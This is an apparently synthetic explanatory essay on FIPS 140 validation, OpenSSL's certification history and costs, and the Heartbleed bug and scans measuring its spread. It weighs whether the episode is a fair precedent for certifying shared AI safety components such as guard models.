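# FIPS 140 validation, OpenSSL and Heartbleed as a precedent for certified AI safety components

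## Cryptographic modules, OpenSSL and the Heartbleed bug

The US and Canadian governments use Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) to decide which encryption products may protect their sensitive information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues the standard. Independent laboratories test products against it, and NIST and a Canadian partner agency publish a list of the ones that pass.

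People outside government procurement mostly know FIPS 140 from a story about its side effects. In this story, testing was so expensive that companies stopped writing their own encryption code and relied on a few tested libraries, especially OpenSSL. In April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a serious bug, Heartbleed, and a large part of the internet had to patch in the same week. Some people now cite the episode as a warning about AI. If governments certify the parts of AI products that prevent harm, developers may come to rely on a few certified parts, and a single flaw could then affect everyone who uses them.

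### Encryption libraries and the two halves of OpenSSL

Most programs contain no encryption code of their own. To protect a visitor's password as it crosses the network, a web server calls an encryption library, which is ready-made code for other programs to use. The library scrambles data so that only a holder of the right key can read it. It also computes hashes (short fingerprints that change when anyone alters the data), makes and checks digital signatures, and generates keys. Mistakes in such code are easy to make and hard to see from outside, since badly encrypted data can look as scrambled as well-encrypted data. So programmers had good reason to share libraries whether or not any government asked for testing.

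OpenSSL is a free, open-source library of this kind. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a study that Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues presented in November 2014, reports that the project began in 1998 and that by then it was widely used in server software for the web, email, private networks and messaging, including the popular web servers Apache and Nginx.

OpenSSL has two main libraries, described in its *ossl-guide-libraries-introduction*. libcrypto provides general-purpose cryptography, including encryption, signatures and hashes, along with some supporting functions. libssl implements TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, which lets two machines agree on keys and then exchange encrypted messages. A lot of protocol code is bookkeeping. It reads each incoming message, works out its type and length, tracks the state of the connection, and calls libcrypto to encrypt or decrypt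 data.

Some programs use libcrypto but not libssl. One is OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. CIRCL (2014), Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, listed OpenSSH as unaffected by Heartbleed because it uses some of OpenSSL's cryptographic functions but not the TLS part.

### Cryptographic modules and who has to buy them

FIPS 140 validation applies to a cryptographic module, which is narrower than a product. NIST's glossary entry *cryptographic module* defines this as the set of hardware, software or firmware that implements approved security functions, including algorithms and key generation, inside a boundary. The neighbouring entry, *cryptographic boundary*, describes the boundary as an "explicitly defined continuous perimeter" around all the module's components. Laboratories test what lies inside the boundary but not code outside it, even when that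 code ships in the same download.

The idea of a cryptographic module makes most sense for a hardware device. *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?*, a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, uses a Dutch voice-encryption device from 1973 to illustrate what the standard's designers had in mind. Plaintext enters at one port, encrypted data leaves at another, and someone types in the keys at the front. A software library has no casing, and Green thought fitting the hardware rules to something like OpenSSL took a good deal of creative reinterpretation.

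OpenSSL's developers split off a separate piece for validation. Before OpenSSL 3.0 this was called the FIPS Object Module; since that release it has been the FIPS provider, a file of algorithm implementations that a program loads explicitly. Under the instructions that accompany the source code, users build this file from a validated version but can build everything else, including the TLS code, from the newest release. The example in the instructions combines the provider from version 3.1.2 with version 3.5.0. A product can therefore legitimately contain both validated OpenSSL code and a much larger amount of unvalidated OpenSSL code.

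NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, which dates from 17 July 1995. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and submits a report for the CMVP to review. If the report passes, the CMVP issues a validation, the official finding that this version of the module meets the standard, and publishes a numbered certificate. (In everyday use, validation is loosely called "certification".) According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), which the institute still updates, more than 1,000 modules have active certificates and the program has validated more than 5,000 since it began.

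A buyer can learn from certificate number 5581 that the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for programs in the Go language, is validated at the lowest of the standard's four security levels until 12 November 2031. Under the certificate's caveat, the validation holds only when the module runs in its approved mode, and there is no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside.

The standard has had three editions. FIPS 140-1 came out in 1994 and FIPS 140-2 in 2001, and the Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. Old certificates move to a historical list, which agencies should not use for new purchases, though they may keep buying and running those modules for existing systems. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all FIPS 140-2 certificates to that list.

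FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), applies to all US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and to systems that contractors run for them. Private companies may adopt the standard but need not. NIST states on the home page of its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that, for agencies, data under unvalidated encryption counts as plaintext, as if it had never been encrypted.

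A firm that wants to sell a firewall or a database to a US agency needs a validated module in the product, and a better module without a certificate does not qualify. Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016) reported that OpenSSL 1.1, a much-improved release produced after Heartbleed, could not legally be used in federal systems because it lacked FIPS 140-2 validation. A company named SafeLogic had stepped in to get it validated.

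NIST warns in FIPS 140-3 that conformance to the standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and it leaves the operator responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How Heartbleed worked

TLS's optional heartbeat extension lets one end of a connection check that the other is still there by sending a short message, which the other end sends back. The designers wanted it mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that lack the session management of ordinary web traffic. Ordinary TLS runs over TCP, the internet's standard method of reliable delivery, and can rely on TCP for this check.

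A heartbeat request has four parts: one byte for the message type, two bytes stating the payload's length, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. If a client sends "bird" and gives the length as 4, the server stores the request in memory, copies four bytes from the start of the payload, and returns "bird".

Now suppose the client sends the same four letters but gives the length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The faulty code did not compare this length with the size of the message it had received. It copied 65,535 bytes from the same starting place, beginning with "bird" and the padding and continuing into whatever came next in the server's memory. It sent all of this, about 64 KB, back to the client, which could repeat the request to get more.

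The data an attacker got back depended partly on luck. A busy web server's memory holds visitors' passwords and the contents of recent pages, and it may also hold the server's private key, which the server uses to prove its identity. GCVE's vulnerability record, *FKIE_CVE-2014-0160* (2014), mentions a demonstration that obtained private keys. An attacker with the key could impersonate the site and, in some configurations, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. A malicious server could also use the bug to read the memory of a client that connected to it.

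The bug was in OpenSSL's TLS and DTLS code, in the files t1_lib.c and d1_both.c, not in its encryption algorithms. OpenSSL's advisory (2014) attributed it to a missing bounds check, and the corrected code discards any heartbeat request whose stated length exceeds its real payload. Operators who could not upgrade had to recompile the library with heartbeats switched off. Durumeric and colleagues pointed out that no configuration setting would disable them. Few people had paid attention to the extension before April 2014, but many servers offered it because the vulnerable versions enabled it by default.

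OpenSSL releases contained the flaw for more than two years before it became public. The project added the heartbeat code on 31 December 2011, about two months before the extension's specification appeared, and released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Older versions did not have the feature, so they were not affected. Neel Mehta of Google found the bug on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the bug independently on 2 April and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which told the OpenSSL team on 7 April.

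The bug was unlikely to stay secret after two separate discoveries, so the OpenSSL team published the fix the same day, as version 1.0.1g, at 17:49 UTC. The security advisory followed almost three hours later. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook had known about the bug in advance. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, whose customers also ran the vulnerable code, learned of it along with everyone else.

### The common story as four claims

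The lesson that people draw from all this depends on four claims in a row:

1. Validation is costly.
2. The cost pushed vendors onto a few validated libraries.
3. That concentration is why Heartbleed hit so much at once.
4. Certified AI safety components would go the same way.

An AI safety component is a separable part of an AI product that exists to prevent harm, such as a filter on a model's inputs and outputs. The most common reusable kind is the guard model, which classifies requests or responses as allowed or not allowed.

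Program documents and participants' accounts can settle whether validation is costly, and early testimony suggests it was at least slow. *OpenSSL Now FIPS 140-2 Certified* (Schneier, 2007) relays a report that OpenSSL's validation had taken five years, so the approved code was more than three years old on the day of approval. Marquess, who had steered the process, expected the next round to go more smoothly because his side now understood the requirements. *Case Study* (Wheeler, 2013), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, describes a later validation of OpenSSL's module, which produced certificate number 1747 in June 2012.

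The claim about vendors is harder to prove. Validation records can show how many products rely on the same few modules, but not why vendors chose them. OpenSSL was free and had been available for nine years when Schneier reported its validation in 2007, so some of its popularity must have had nothing to do with FIPS 140. To support the claim, we would need evidence from vendors who had a real choice, wanted something else, and took OpenSSL's module because a validation of their own was too expensive.

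Internet-wide scans measure how many servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of popular HTTPS sites (those serving web traffic over TLS) were vulnerable. Source code, vulnerability records and the validated module's documents show whether the faulty code was inside the boundary that the laboratories had tested. Both kinds of evidence matter because a site could rely on OpenSSL without relying on its validated module. Yahoo, Flickr and OkCupid were all vulnerable, and FIPS 140 did not require any of them to use a validated module for their ordinary visitors.

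Route Fifty reported that the federal government largely avoided significant fallout from Heartbleed, which doesn't fit the common story. If that is true, the buyers most strictly bound by FIPS 140 did better than many who could ignore it. But the claim is one sentence in a trade article, with no figures in the passage, and it may have a mundane explanation. An agency that still ran an older version of OpenSSL, or Microsoft's web server, was safe for reasons unrelated to validation.

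The security analyst Dan Geer, writing in Lawfare, used Heartbleed to illustrate common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw. But he thought OpenSSL was not deployed widely enough to be an internet-scale monoculture, since the flaw affected only a fraction of servers and not every client. He called the damage in 2014 substantial, but on his account it was well short of the worst case.

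The evidence on AI safety components is indirect. Models and experiments can compare one shared component with several different ones, and case reports from cryptography and other fields can show how often certified components have serious defects. The AI rules matter as much as this evidence. FIPS 140 created demand for a separately certified part that vendors could reuse, but a rule for certifying whole AI systems, or the way a company manages them, might not.

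## How a module is validated, what it costs, and why vendors reuse validated code

Validation may cost enough to push vendors toward other people's code, depending on what they have to do to get it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes the current steps. OpenSSL went through an earlier version of them, with the same parties in the same order.

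### From the vendor's boundary to the certificate

The vendor's first and most important decision is where to draw the module boundary. OpenSSL's developers drew it tightly, and the FIPS module that Wheeler studied was about one-sixth the size of the full library. The vendor also decides which services the module offers and how it will obtain random data for its keys. The vendor then supplies the material for the security policy, a public document that describes the module and how buyers must install and run it.

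Next the vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. A laboratory known for being strict may lose customers, and Matthew Green noted on Cryptography Engineering that laboratories compete on price, though he had worked with excellent ones. NIST prohibits the more obvious conflicts of interest. A laboratory may not test a module if it designed or coded any part of it, wrote the original documentation, or owns a stake in it. It may reformat the vendor's existing documentation to meet the requirements, as long as it can trace each piece back to the original. The CMVP can charge the laboratory extra for a poorly prepared report.

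The tester works through a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true of any module at a given security level. For each one, the international test standard ISO/IEC 24759 specifies what evidence the vendor must provide and what the tester must do. The laboratory reads the documentation and source code, runs the tests, and writes up each assertion separately. If something fails, the vendor fixes it and resubmits the module, so a failure delays validation but does not end the attempt.

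A separate program tests the algorithms. Testers give the implementation inputs whose correct outputs they know, and compare the results. An implementation of AES, the standard cipher, receives a key and a message and must return the one correct ciphertext. NIST's public record for certificate 1747, OpenSSL's 2012 validation, lists ten algorithm test certificates for AES alone.

Once the module passes, the laboratory sends its report to the CMVP, where it waits for a reviewer. The reviewer sends back comments, and the laboratory answers them after talking to the vendor, until the reviewer has no more questions. If the laboratory leaves comments unanswered for 90 days, the CMVP puts the case on hold, and after 180 days drops it. The CMVP may also drop a case that is still open two years after review began. A vendor whose case is dropped has to start over and pay again.

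The certificate gives the module's version number and its operational environments, the combinations of operating system and processor on which the laboratory tested it. Buyers have to check that they are being offered the listed version. A module loses its validated status if it is changed without validation or revalidation. For example, Certificate 1747 covers one particular archive of source code, and adding, deleting or altering anything in that archive while building the module makes the module non-compliant.

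A certificate also states one of FIPS 140's four security levels. The laboratory assesses a module against these levels in 11 areas, including authentication and physical security.

- **Level 1** asks for approved algorithms, correctly implemented, and no special physical protection.
- **Level 2** requires visible evidence of tampering and a check on the operator's role.
- **Level 3** requires the module to resist and respond to attempts to get inside it, and to identify individual operators.
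- **Level 4** adds protection on every side and against abnormal conditions such as extreme voltage or temperature.

The encryption is equally strong at all four security levels, according to *FIPS 140-3* by SafeLogic, which sells validated modules. Under the 2001 edition of the standard, a module needed hardware to reach level 2 or higher overall, so OpenSSL's module had a level 1 certificate, with higher ratings for authentication and for the vendor's design process.

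### What the testing leaves out

Green thought that none of this amounted to a serious code review. On Cryptography Engineering, he wrote that validation establishes three things: there is a proper checklist for using the module, the module uses only approved algorithms in approved ways, and its outputs match the laboratory's test vectors. He considered matching the vectors mostly, but not entirely, the same as a correct implementation. He wrote that validation would not find subtle attacks that exploit bad padding or small timing differences, and would certainly not find a clever backdoor. He granted that it removes some stupid mistakes and that a vendor's own engineers probably find bugs during the long preparation.

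The laboratories read source code to decide whether assertions hold. One commenter under Schneier's 2007 post insisted that they do so even for modules that vendors ship only in compiled form. But a tester checking that the self-test runs before the first encryption has no particular reason to notice a function elsewhere that reads past the end of its buffer.

Nobody tests the product around the module either. A firewall maker can put a validated module in its product and advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. The firewall might encrypt with a key that an attacker could guess, or send some traffic without calling the module.

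Outsiders can challenge a certificate after the CMVP has issued it, but they must send a signed letter that identifies the certificate and the specific requirements they think the module fails. The CMVP forwards the letter to the laboratory that did the original testing, which gives its opinion on a complaint about its own work. The CMVP then decides whether it agrees.

### What a validation costs

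NIST charges $16,000 to review a new module at level 1, rising to $19,000 at level 4. These fees took effect in January 2025, and NIST kept them for 2026. A complicated or badly prepared report can add $3,000 or $4,000, and a vendor that submits its own source of random data for validation pays another $5,500. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, NIST charged $6,000 for the level 1 review.

Some vendors now also pay a fee to submit fixes for security holes. *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, explained that under FIPS 140-2 the CMVP waived its fee for patches to publicly listed vulnerabilities to encourage vendors to make them. The equivalent submission under FIPS 140-3 costs $2,500.

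Laboratory prices are harder to establish because laboratories set their own, and NIST tells vendors to ask them directly. The public estimates come from people who sold validation work. In user notes from August 2016, OpenSSL put the typical cost of an uncomplicated validation at about $50,000. Steve Marquess, who handled the business side of OpenSSL's validations, estimated in 2010 that a new validation of its module would cost between $50,000 and $150,000, depending on the number of platforms and how much of the code needed reworking.

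NIST's fee has risen by about $10,000 since 2016. Adding that increase to these estimates gives a rough range of $60,000 to $160,000 in outside bills for a new software module today. The actual cost is probably higher, because the estimates use laboratory prices that are at least ten years old.

The range also excludes the cost of the vendor's own staff. Corsec's *The True Cost of FIPS 140-2 Validation* lists the time engineers spend on documents and on the laboratory's questions, and the sales a firm loses while it waits, but gives no figures for either. Corsec sells help with the paperwork, so it has a reason to emphasize this work. Higaki (2013), SafeLogic's co-founder, made a similar argument in *If Time Equals Money* to sell a quicker alternative. He wrote that a validation traditionally took a year or more, that he had seen one take 16 months, and that government customers would buy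 another product in the meantime.

The time estimates, at least, are similar. OpenSSL's notes gave 6 to 12 months as typical, and Wheeler, who had no commercial interest, thought most validations took less than a year.

A large company that expects federal sales can afford $100,000, and the lost year probably matters more to it. A volunteer project that gives its software away has no sales to make up for the expense or the delay.

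### OpenSSL's first certificate

The idea of validating OpenSSL came from a user. According to Wheeler, developers of a medical logistics system at the US Defense Department chose OpenSSL in 2001 because it worked efficiently and they did not want to pay for an expensive proprietary replacement. They decided to sponsor a validation and hired the Open Source Software Institute to coordinate it, with Marquess as technical lead. Accounts differ on when the work began. Some date the project to 2003 and say the government's money ran out six months later, while Marquess described about four years of effort in July 2006.

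In this case, the department preferred OpenSSL before it was validated, and sought a certificate so that it could keep using it.

The work took so long partly because the CMVP had dealt mainly with hardware and compiled programs. OpenSSL's users compile the library themselves on many kinds of machines, so the CMVP had to approve source code together with exact build instructions. Competing vendors also raised objections throughout.

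The CMVP awarded a validation on 19 January 2006 and withdrew it four days later. In March it issued certificate 642 but marked it as not available, which made it nearly useless to buyers. On Thursday 15 June, by Marquess's account, the CMVP gave the team until Monday to make a long list of changes or start over. Stephen Henson, who wrote most of the code, was on holiday with a slow internet connection, but he worked through the night and produced a solution. In mid-July the CMVP announced that it had revoked the validation, but reversed this within days and blamed a clerical error on its website.

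The CMVP had found a real problem, though the episode sounds like bureaucratic farce and OpenSSL's supporters mostly told it that way. The module's boundary was in the wrong place because code inside it called code outside it, including the library that did arithmetic on very large numbers. Those numbers can include private keys, so anyone who replaced the outside code could read the keys.

Richard Salz, writing in a personal capacity on a developers' mailing list, said he had seen an analysis with a sample program that exploited this to print the private keys on the screen and make the random-number function return the same value every time. He blamed the laboratory for trusting the vendor and said a single command would have exposed the fault.

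Marquess (2006), in *FIPS 140-2 Validation Revoked*, defended the laboratory, saying it had examined the compiled code in minute detail. He also argued that level 1 does not require a module to withstand an attacker who can alter software on the same machine. The team had at first understood from the official guidance that the arithmetic library could stay outside the module's boundary, but had since moved it inside. Marquess agreed with the CMVP that the team had been less careful than it should have been, and said the CMVP was "doing the right thing".

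Marquess's concession carries some weight because he had every reason to play down the CMVP's objection. He believed the critique Salz had seen came from Tim Hudson, who co-wrote OpenSSL's predecessor and had since joined RSA Security, a seller of rival cryptographic software. A competitor who stood to gain from delay appears to have caught a fault that the laboratory had passed.

The module finally received certificate 733 on 6 February 2007, when its code was already dated. Before the end of the year, OpenSSL had to disclose a flaw in the module's random-number generator.

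### Certificate 1747 and the sponsors

Marquess co-founded the OpenSSL Software Foundation in 2009. Despite its name, it was a for-profit company that sold support, consulting and help with validation. By 2010 it needed a new validation, because changes to the CMVP's rules threatened to make the existing module unusable after that year.

Many organisations wanted the new module, but almost none wanted to pay for it. Wheeler explained that the government had assumed suppliers would pay for validation and recover the money through higher prices, but OpenSSL was free. Anyone could use the module once it was validated, so each organisation waited for another to fund it.

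DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ended the standoff by paying for two platforms, because it needed OpenSSL on Android phones for a project of its own. Marquess told Wheeler that without DARPA the validation "would never have even started". More than a dozen sponsors, including four government agencies, later joined and paid for additional platforms or algorithms. The work began in January 2011 and took 18 months instead of the planned 12. At least three months of the overrun came from algorithms the team added late. By the end of August 2013, certificate 1747 covered 63 operational environments.

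Wheeler worked for an outside research institute, but much of his material came from private interviews, and he quotes Marquess more than any other participant. Readers can check the number of platforms and the dates against the CMVP's public list, but not the account of the sponsors' motives. That account is what one would expect when a free product is expensive to validate.

The foundation could keep adding platforms through short updates called change letters. A sponsor paid a modest amount to have its platform tested, and anyone could then use the module on that platform for free. Marquess said in February 2015 that hundreds of companies had used the modules at little or no cost, and that these platform additions had provided most of the funding for the validations.

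That income depended on the CMVP accepting new platforms. In *End of the line for the OpenSSL FIPS Object Module?*, Marquess (2015) announced on 25 February that the CMVP had stopped accepting them. The dispute concerned hypervisors, which let several virtual machines share one computer. The CMVP wanted the certificate to list the hypervisor's exact version number for each platform that used one. This would have narrowed the entries that earlier sponsors had paid for, and government purchasing officers might then have refused to accept a newer version of the same hypervisor. If the foundation refused, sponsors waiting to add platforms could not do so. Marquess called both groups of sponsors hostages.

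In March, the foundation found a way around the problem by splitting the validation in three (Marquess, 2015, *FIPS 140-2 hostage rescue underway*). It submitted two copies of the module under slightly different names on 17 April. In June, Marquess reported in *FIPS 140-2 hostages executed*, signed Steve M., that the CMVP had deleted 16 platforms from the certificate, so anyone running the module on them suddenly had an unvalidated module. In September, the CMVP partly restored some of them (Marquess, 2015, *FIPS module 2.0.10 revision approved*).

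The two copies used the same module, laboratory and paperwork, and their names differed by one letter. Marquess reported that the CMVP approved one after 69 days and the other after 210, and he suspected that different reviewers had handled them. One pair can't show how often this happens. Marquess had an interest as a seller, but that doesn't affect the approval dates, which are public.

The hypervisor dispute is harder to judge because almost all of the account comes from Marquess. The rule had some technical basis. A user who questioned him on the mailing list mentioned that random-number generation can suffer on virtual machines. In its current manual, NIST commits to avoid applying new guidance retroactively, but adds that the status of earlier validations may still change. The events of 2015 are consistent with both parts of that policy.

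By early 2016, certificate 1747 and its two copies covered more than 120 platforms. Marquess estimated that retesting them all would cost over $800,000, or nearly $7,000 a platform, and he declared the shared model dead. Covering so many platforms had made the module useful, but it also meant that any rule requiring a retest could make it too expensive to maintain. OpenSSL announced a new effort that July, but its next validated module, for version 3.0, did not arrive until 2022, ten years after 1747.

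### Embedding, rebranding and private labels

A vendor that doesn't want to validate code of its own can reuse a validated module in several ways.

| Route | Code | Name on the certificate | NIST's fee in 2026 | Other published prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | The module's owner | None | OpenSSL's module is free |
| Rebranded certificate | Unchanged | The vendor | $2,500 | Free in 2022 to OpenSSL's premium support customers |
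| Private-label validation | The vendor's own build, sometimes modified | The vendor | $16,000 at level 1 | $30,000 package for two platforms, about 2010 |
| New validation | The vendor's own | The vendor | $16,000 to $19,000 | About $50,000 in 2016 |

For many purposes, a vendor only needs to embed the validated module in its product and refer customers to the existing certificate. When discussing whether a vendor has to rebrand, Red Hat employee Reznik answered "no, you don't have to" in the talk *Leveraging OpenSSL*.

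Vendors rebrand anyway, because they want their own name on the government's list. The laboratory submits paperwork for a new certificate that covers the same module. wolfSSL, which sells an encryption library, says such a certificate can make buying easier for government and corporate clients. The vendor generally needs the module owner's permission, and SafeLogic's *Why FIPS Rebranding Is Not Enough* reports that some open-source projects charge a yearly fee for it.

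A private-label validation involves more work, because the vendor builds its own binary module from the validated source code and puts that module through a separate validation. According to Marquess, some vendors did this because they wanted a module with their own brand, others because they needed a level 2 certificate, and others because they wanted to appear on the CMVP's list of validations in progress, since certain government buyers would buy based on that listing. NIST now warns that a place on the list does not imply or guarantee validation.

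Companies most often needed their own validation because of a small change to the code. OpenSSL told users that even the smallest change to the source or the build process required one. atsec's account seems more lenient, since it requires a completely new validation only when changes affect more than 30% of the security-relevant code. But the shorter routes for smaller changes are open only to the vendor that holds the certificate. A company using someone else's module could not file an update to it, so a one-line change to suit its own hardware meant starting a validation in its own name.

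Even then, copying saved a lot. OpenSSL's developers had already written the self-tests and documentation to suit the standard, and the foundation had handled enough of these cases to offer a fixed price. Its $30,000 package cost less than the $50,000 to $150,000 that Marquess expected to spend on the shared module. A company that wrote its own module would also have had to pay cryptographers to design and maintain it.

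Marquess complained in 2016 that the copies did nothing for other OpenSSL users and contributed nothing to the shared validations on which they depended. This was true of copies that other firms arranged, but his own foundation had earned money from private labels. It stopped offering them, though accounts of the date differ. In *Farewell, Private Label*, Higaki (2013) said that the foundation had already halted the program, and offered SafeLogic's own OpenSSL-compatible module as a replacement. OpenSSL's notes give the date as 2015.

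The OpenSSL wiki's *FIPS modules* explained that anyone could cite a copied certificate that someone else had paid for, because it referred to the same freely licensed module. That module had more than 200 tested platforms across all the copies by 2017.

This testimony shows that reuse was much cheaper than a new validation, and that vendors took advantage of it. Wheeler also passed on a report that most validations in 2013 were based on OpenSSL, but didn't say who had counted them. The testimony is weaker evidence that validation made vendors choose OpenSSL. The Defense Department's developers chose it before it had a certificate, and OpenGear, one of the sponsors of 1747, paid because its products already used the library. None of these accounts comes from a firm that had planned to write its own module and gave up because of the price. In 2010 Marquess described large vendors as able to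 sponsor OpenSSL's module or pay about as much to license a proprietary one, so they would have been using somebody else's code either way.

Validation influenced which version of OpenSSL people ran. The module behind certificate 1747 worked only with OpenSSL 1.0.1 and 1.0.2. Until 1.0.2 came out in 2015, a vendor that wanted the module had to use 1.0.1, the release series that introduced the heartbeat code.

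### Who paid for OpenSSL

A few days after Heartbleed became public in April 2014, Marquess described the foundation's finances in a blog post. The foundation normally received about $2,000 a year in donations. In the week after the news, it received roughly 200 donations, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. Its main income came from contracts, at $250 an hour, and it had never taken in $1 million in a year. Henson was the only team member with no other job. Marquess thought at least six people should be working full-time.

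The foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts sitting untouched because nobody qualified had time to do the work. With very few exceptions, customers paid for specific things such as a new feature, a port to their own hardware or a FIPS validation, and not for reviews of old code. Kamp calculated in *Quality Software Costs Money* that $2,000 a year would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to look after half a million lines of code. He left out the contract income, but almost none of it paid for maintenance, so his estimate isn't far off.

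Kamp, a longtime developer of the FreeBSD operating system, also said the foundation did little besides consulting on FIPS tests. Marquess described a wider business but agreed that the FIPS work did harm. He wrote that Defense Department agencies had paid substantial sums for validations over a decade. The work had contorted existing code to satisfy peculiar requirements without improving OpenSSL as a whole, he wrote, and had taken scarce developers away from the main library.

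This was awkward for him to say, because he made part of his living from that work. It also helped his case, because he was asking companies and governments for unrestricted money. The dates partly support him. Henson approved the heartbeat code a year into the validation that led to certificate 1747 and six months before it ended, but nobody has shown that the validation distracted Henson. Marquess pointed out that the code's author had co-written the heartbeat specification, and that large companies and many security researchers had also missed the error for two years. FIPS contracts also brought in money for a team with little other income, so without them OpenSSL's developers might have had even less paid time.

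On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced a larger source of money, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which companies including Google, IBM, Facebook and Microsoft would each pay at least $100,000 a year to support important open-source projects. Its budget was $3.9 million over three years. OpenSSL was first in line but had to share the money with other projects, while Marquess had hoped for a few million a year for OpenSSL alone. By that summer Kamp considered OpenSSL's maintenance and testing funded, and worried about the projects that had not yet had a disaster.

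None of this saved the FIPS business, and according to Marquess, the platform dispute of 2015 ruined it financially. OpenSSL has since begun charging for the copies through its support contracts. When its version 3.0 module received a certificate, OpenSSL (2022) offered premium support customers a free rebranded certificate and paid a laboratory to process it. Customers could not let anyone else rebrand theirs, and had to pay for any extra platforms. OpenSSL now lists premium support, with rebranding included, at $65,000 a year.

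## How far Heartbleed spread: internet-wide scans

Researchers could detect Heartbleed from outside by sending a server a heartbeat message and checking whether it replied. Durumeric and colleagues, who ran the most thorough scans, started on 9 April 2014, two days after the bug became public. By then the operators of the 100 most popular websites had all patched their servers, as had many others. Nobody had counted the vulnerable servers on 7 April, so the number has to be inferred from traces they left.

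### Testing servers without reading their memory

Durumeric and colleagues tested for Heartbleed without exploiting it, which would have copied memory from other people's servers. They modified ZMap, a program for scanning the internet, to send a heartbeat request with no payload, no padding and a stated length of zero. The specification requires a server to discard such a request. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered it with only a few random bytes of padding, while patched versions did not reply.

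The scans tested the Alexa Top 1 Million, a ranking of the most visited websites, and a series of random 1% samples of the public IPv4 address space, the numerical addresses that identify machines on the internet. The random samples also included office printers, home storage boxes and forgotten test servers.

The scanner also had a bug that made it list every machine as safe unless a test showed otherwise, so it recorded machines as safe even when their tests timed out. To find out how often this happened, Durumeric and colleagues compared two scans of the whole address space.

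In the scan of 1 May, the scanner also fetched each server's home page after the Heartbleed test. If it got the page, the test must have finished. It failed to get the page from 24% of the machines, and it had listed 44% of those as safe. Only these machines could have been wrongly listed as safe, so the error rate was at most 0.24 × 0.44, or about 10.5%.

For the scan of 24 April, the researchers counted machines that the scanner had listed as safe but found vulnerable a week later. Hardly anyone removes a security patch, so these machines, 6.5% of the total, must have been vulnerable all along. The true rate could be higher, because this count leaves out machines that the scanner missed in April and whose owners patched them before May. The errors make any count from a single scan somewhat too low, but they were spread evenly across the address space, so they shouldn't distort comparisons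 between groups of servers.

### What share of websites was vulnerable

The most widely repeated figure for Heartbleed's spread was 66% of HTTPS sites. It came from Codenomicon, one of the bug's two discoverers, and was the combined market share of the web servers Apache and Nginx, which normally use OpenSSL, in a survey by the internet research firm Netcraft. Netcraft pointed out in *Half a million widely trusted websites vulnerable to Heartbleed bug* that many of these servers did not offer HTTPS, or did not run a vulnerable version with heartbeats enabled.

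Durumeric and colleagues calculated an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound uses the fact that patched servers normally still offer heartbeats. In their first scan, 60% of the HTTPS sites in the top million offered the heartbeat extension, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. If all of these were vulnerable on 7 April, the vulnerable share of HTTPS sites was 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55%.

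This is an upper bound only if few operators had responded by rebuilding OpenSSL without heartbeats, since their sites would no longer be among the 60%. Durumeric and colleagues thought rebuilding was more work than updating, so most operators probably updated, although Google and Akamai did turn heartbeats off.

The lower bound comes from data collected before the disclosure by SSL Pulse, a monthly survey of popular sites that recorded which TLS versions each site supported. OpenSSL had added TLS 1.1 and 1.2 in the same release as heartbeats, so a site that used OpenSSL and supported either version was almost certainly vulnerable. Of the 171,608 sites surveyed, 56,019 (32.6%) supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software. Multiplying the two percentages gives 23.7%, which the study rounds to 24%. The true share could be higher, because an operator could run the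 vulnerable version with the newer TLS versions switched off.

In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues from Northeastern University, the University of Maryland and Stanford used a different method to identify servers that had been vulnerable. They looked for servers that offered heartbeats but not Max Fragment Length, another optional TLS feature. OpenSSL had never supported that feature, while GnuTLS, the only other likely server library with heartbeats, enabled it by default. The method identified 98.1% of the 8,651 machines that the ZMap team had confirmed as vulnerable on 9 April, most of which had since been patched. It would wrongly include any server upgraded straight from an old, safe version of OpenSSL to the fixed one.

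By this method, vulnerable servers had hosted 28.6% of the TLS certificates in use on the top million domains. A TLS certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to its public key, and is unrelated to a FIPS 140 certificate.

Netcraft's estimate was lower. It found heartbeats enabled on 17.5% of HTTPS sites with trusted TLS certificates, which used about half a million certificates. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to Netcraft's inclusion of unpopular sites.

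| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codenomicon | Market share of Apache and Nginx | 66% |
| Durumeric and colleagues, upper bound | Popular HTTPS sites offering heartbeats on affected software | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | TLS certificates of popular sites on once-vulnerable servers | 28.6% |
| Durumeric and colleagues, lower bound | Popular HTTPS sites with TLS 1.1 or 1.2 on affected software | 24% |
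| Netcraft | All HTTPS sites with trusted TLS certificates and heartbeats enabled | 17.5% |
| Durumeric and colleagues, 9 April scan | Popular HTTPS sites still vulnerable after two days | 11% |

The estimate from Zhang and colleagues is close to the lower bound, so a quarter to a third of popular sites seems more likely than half. But the estimate is for TLS certificates, not sites, and a large site can have many certificates.

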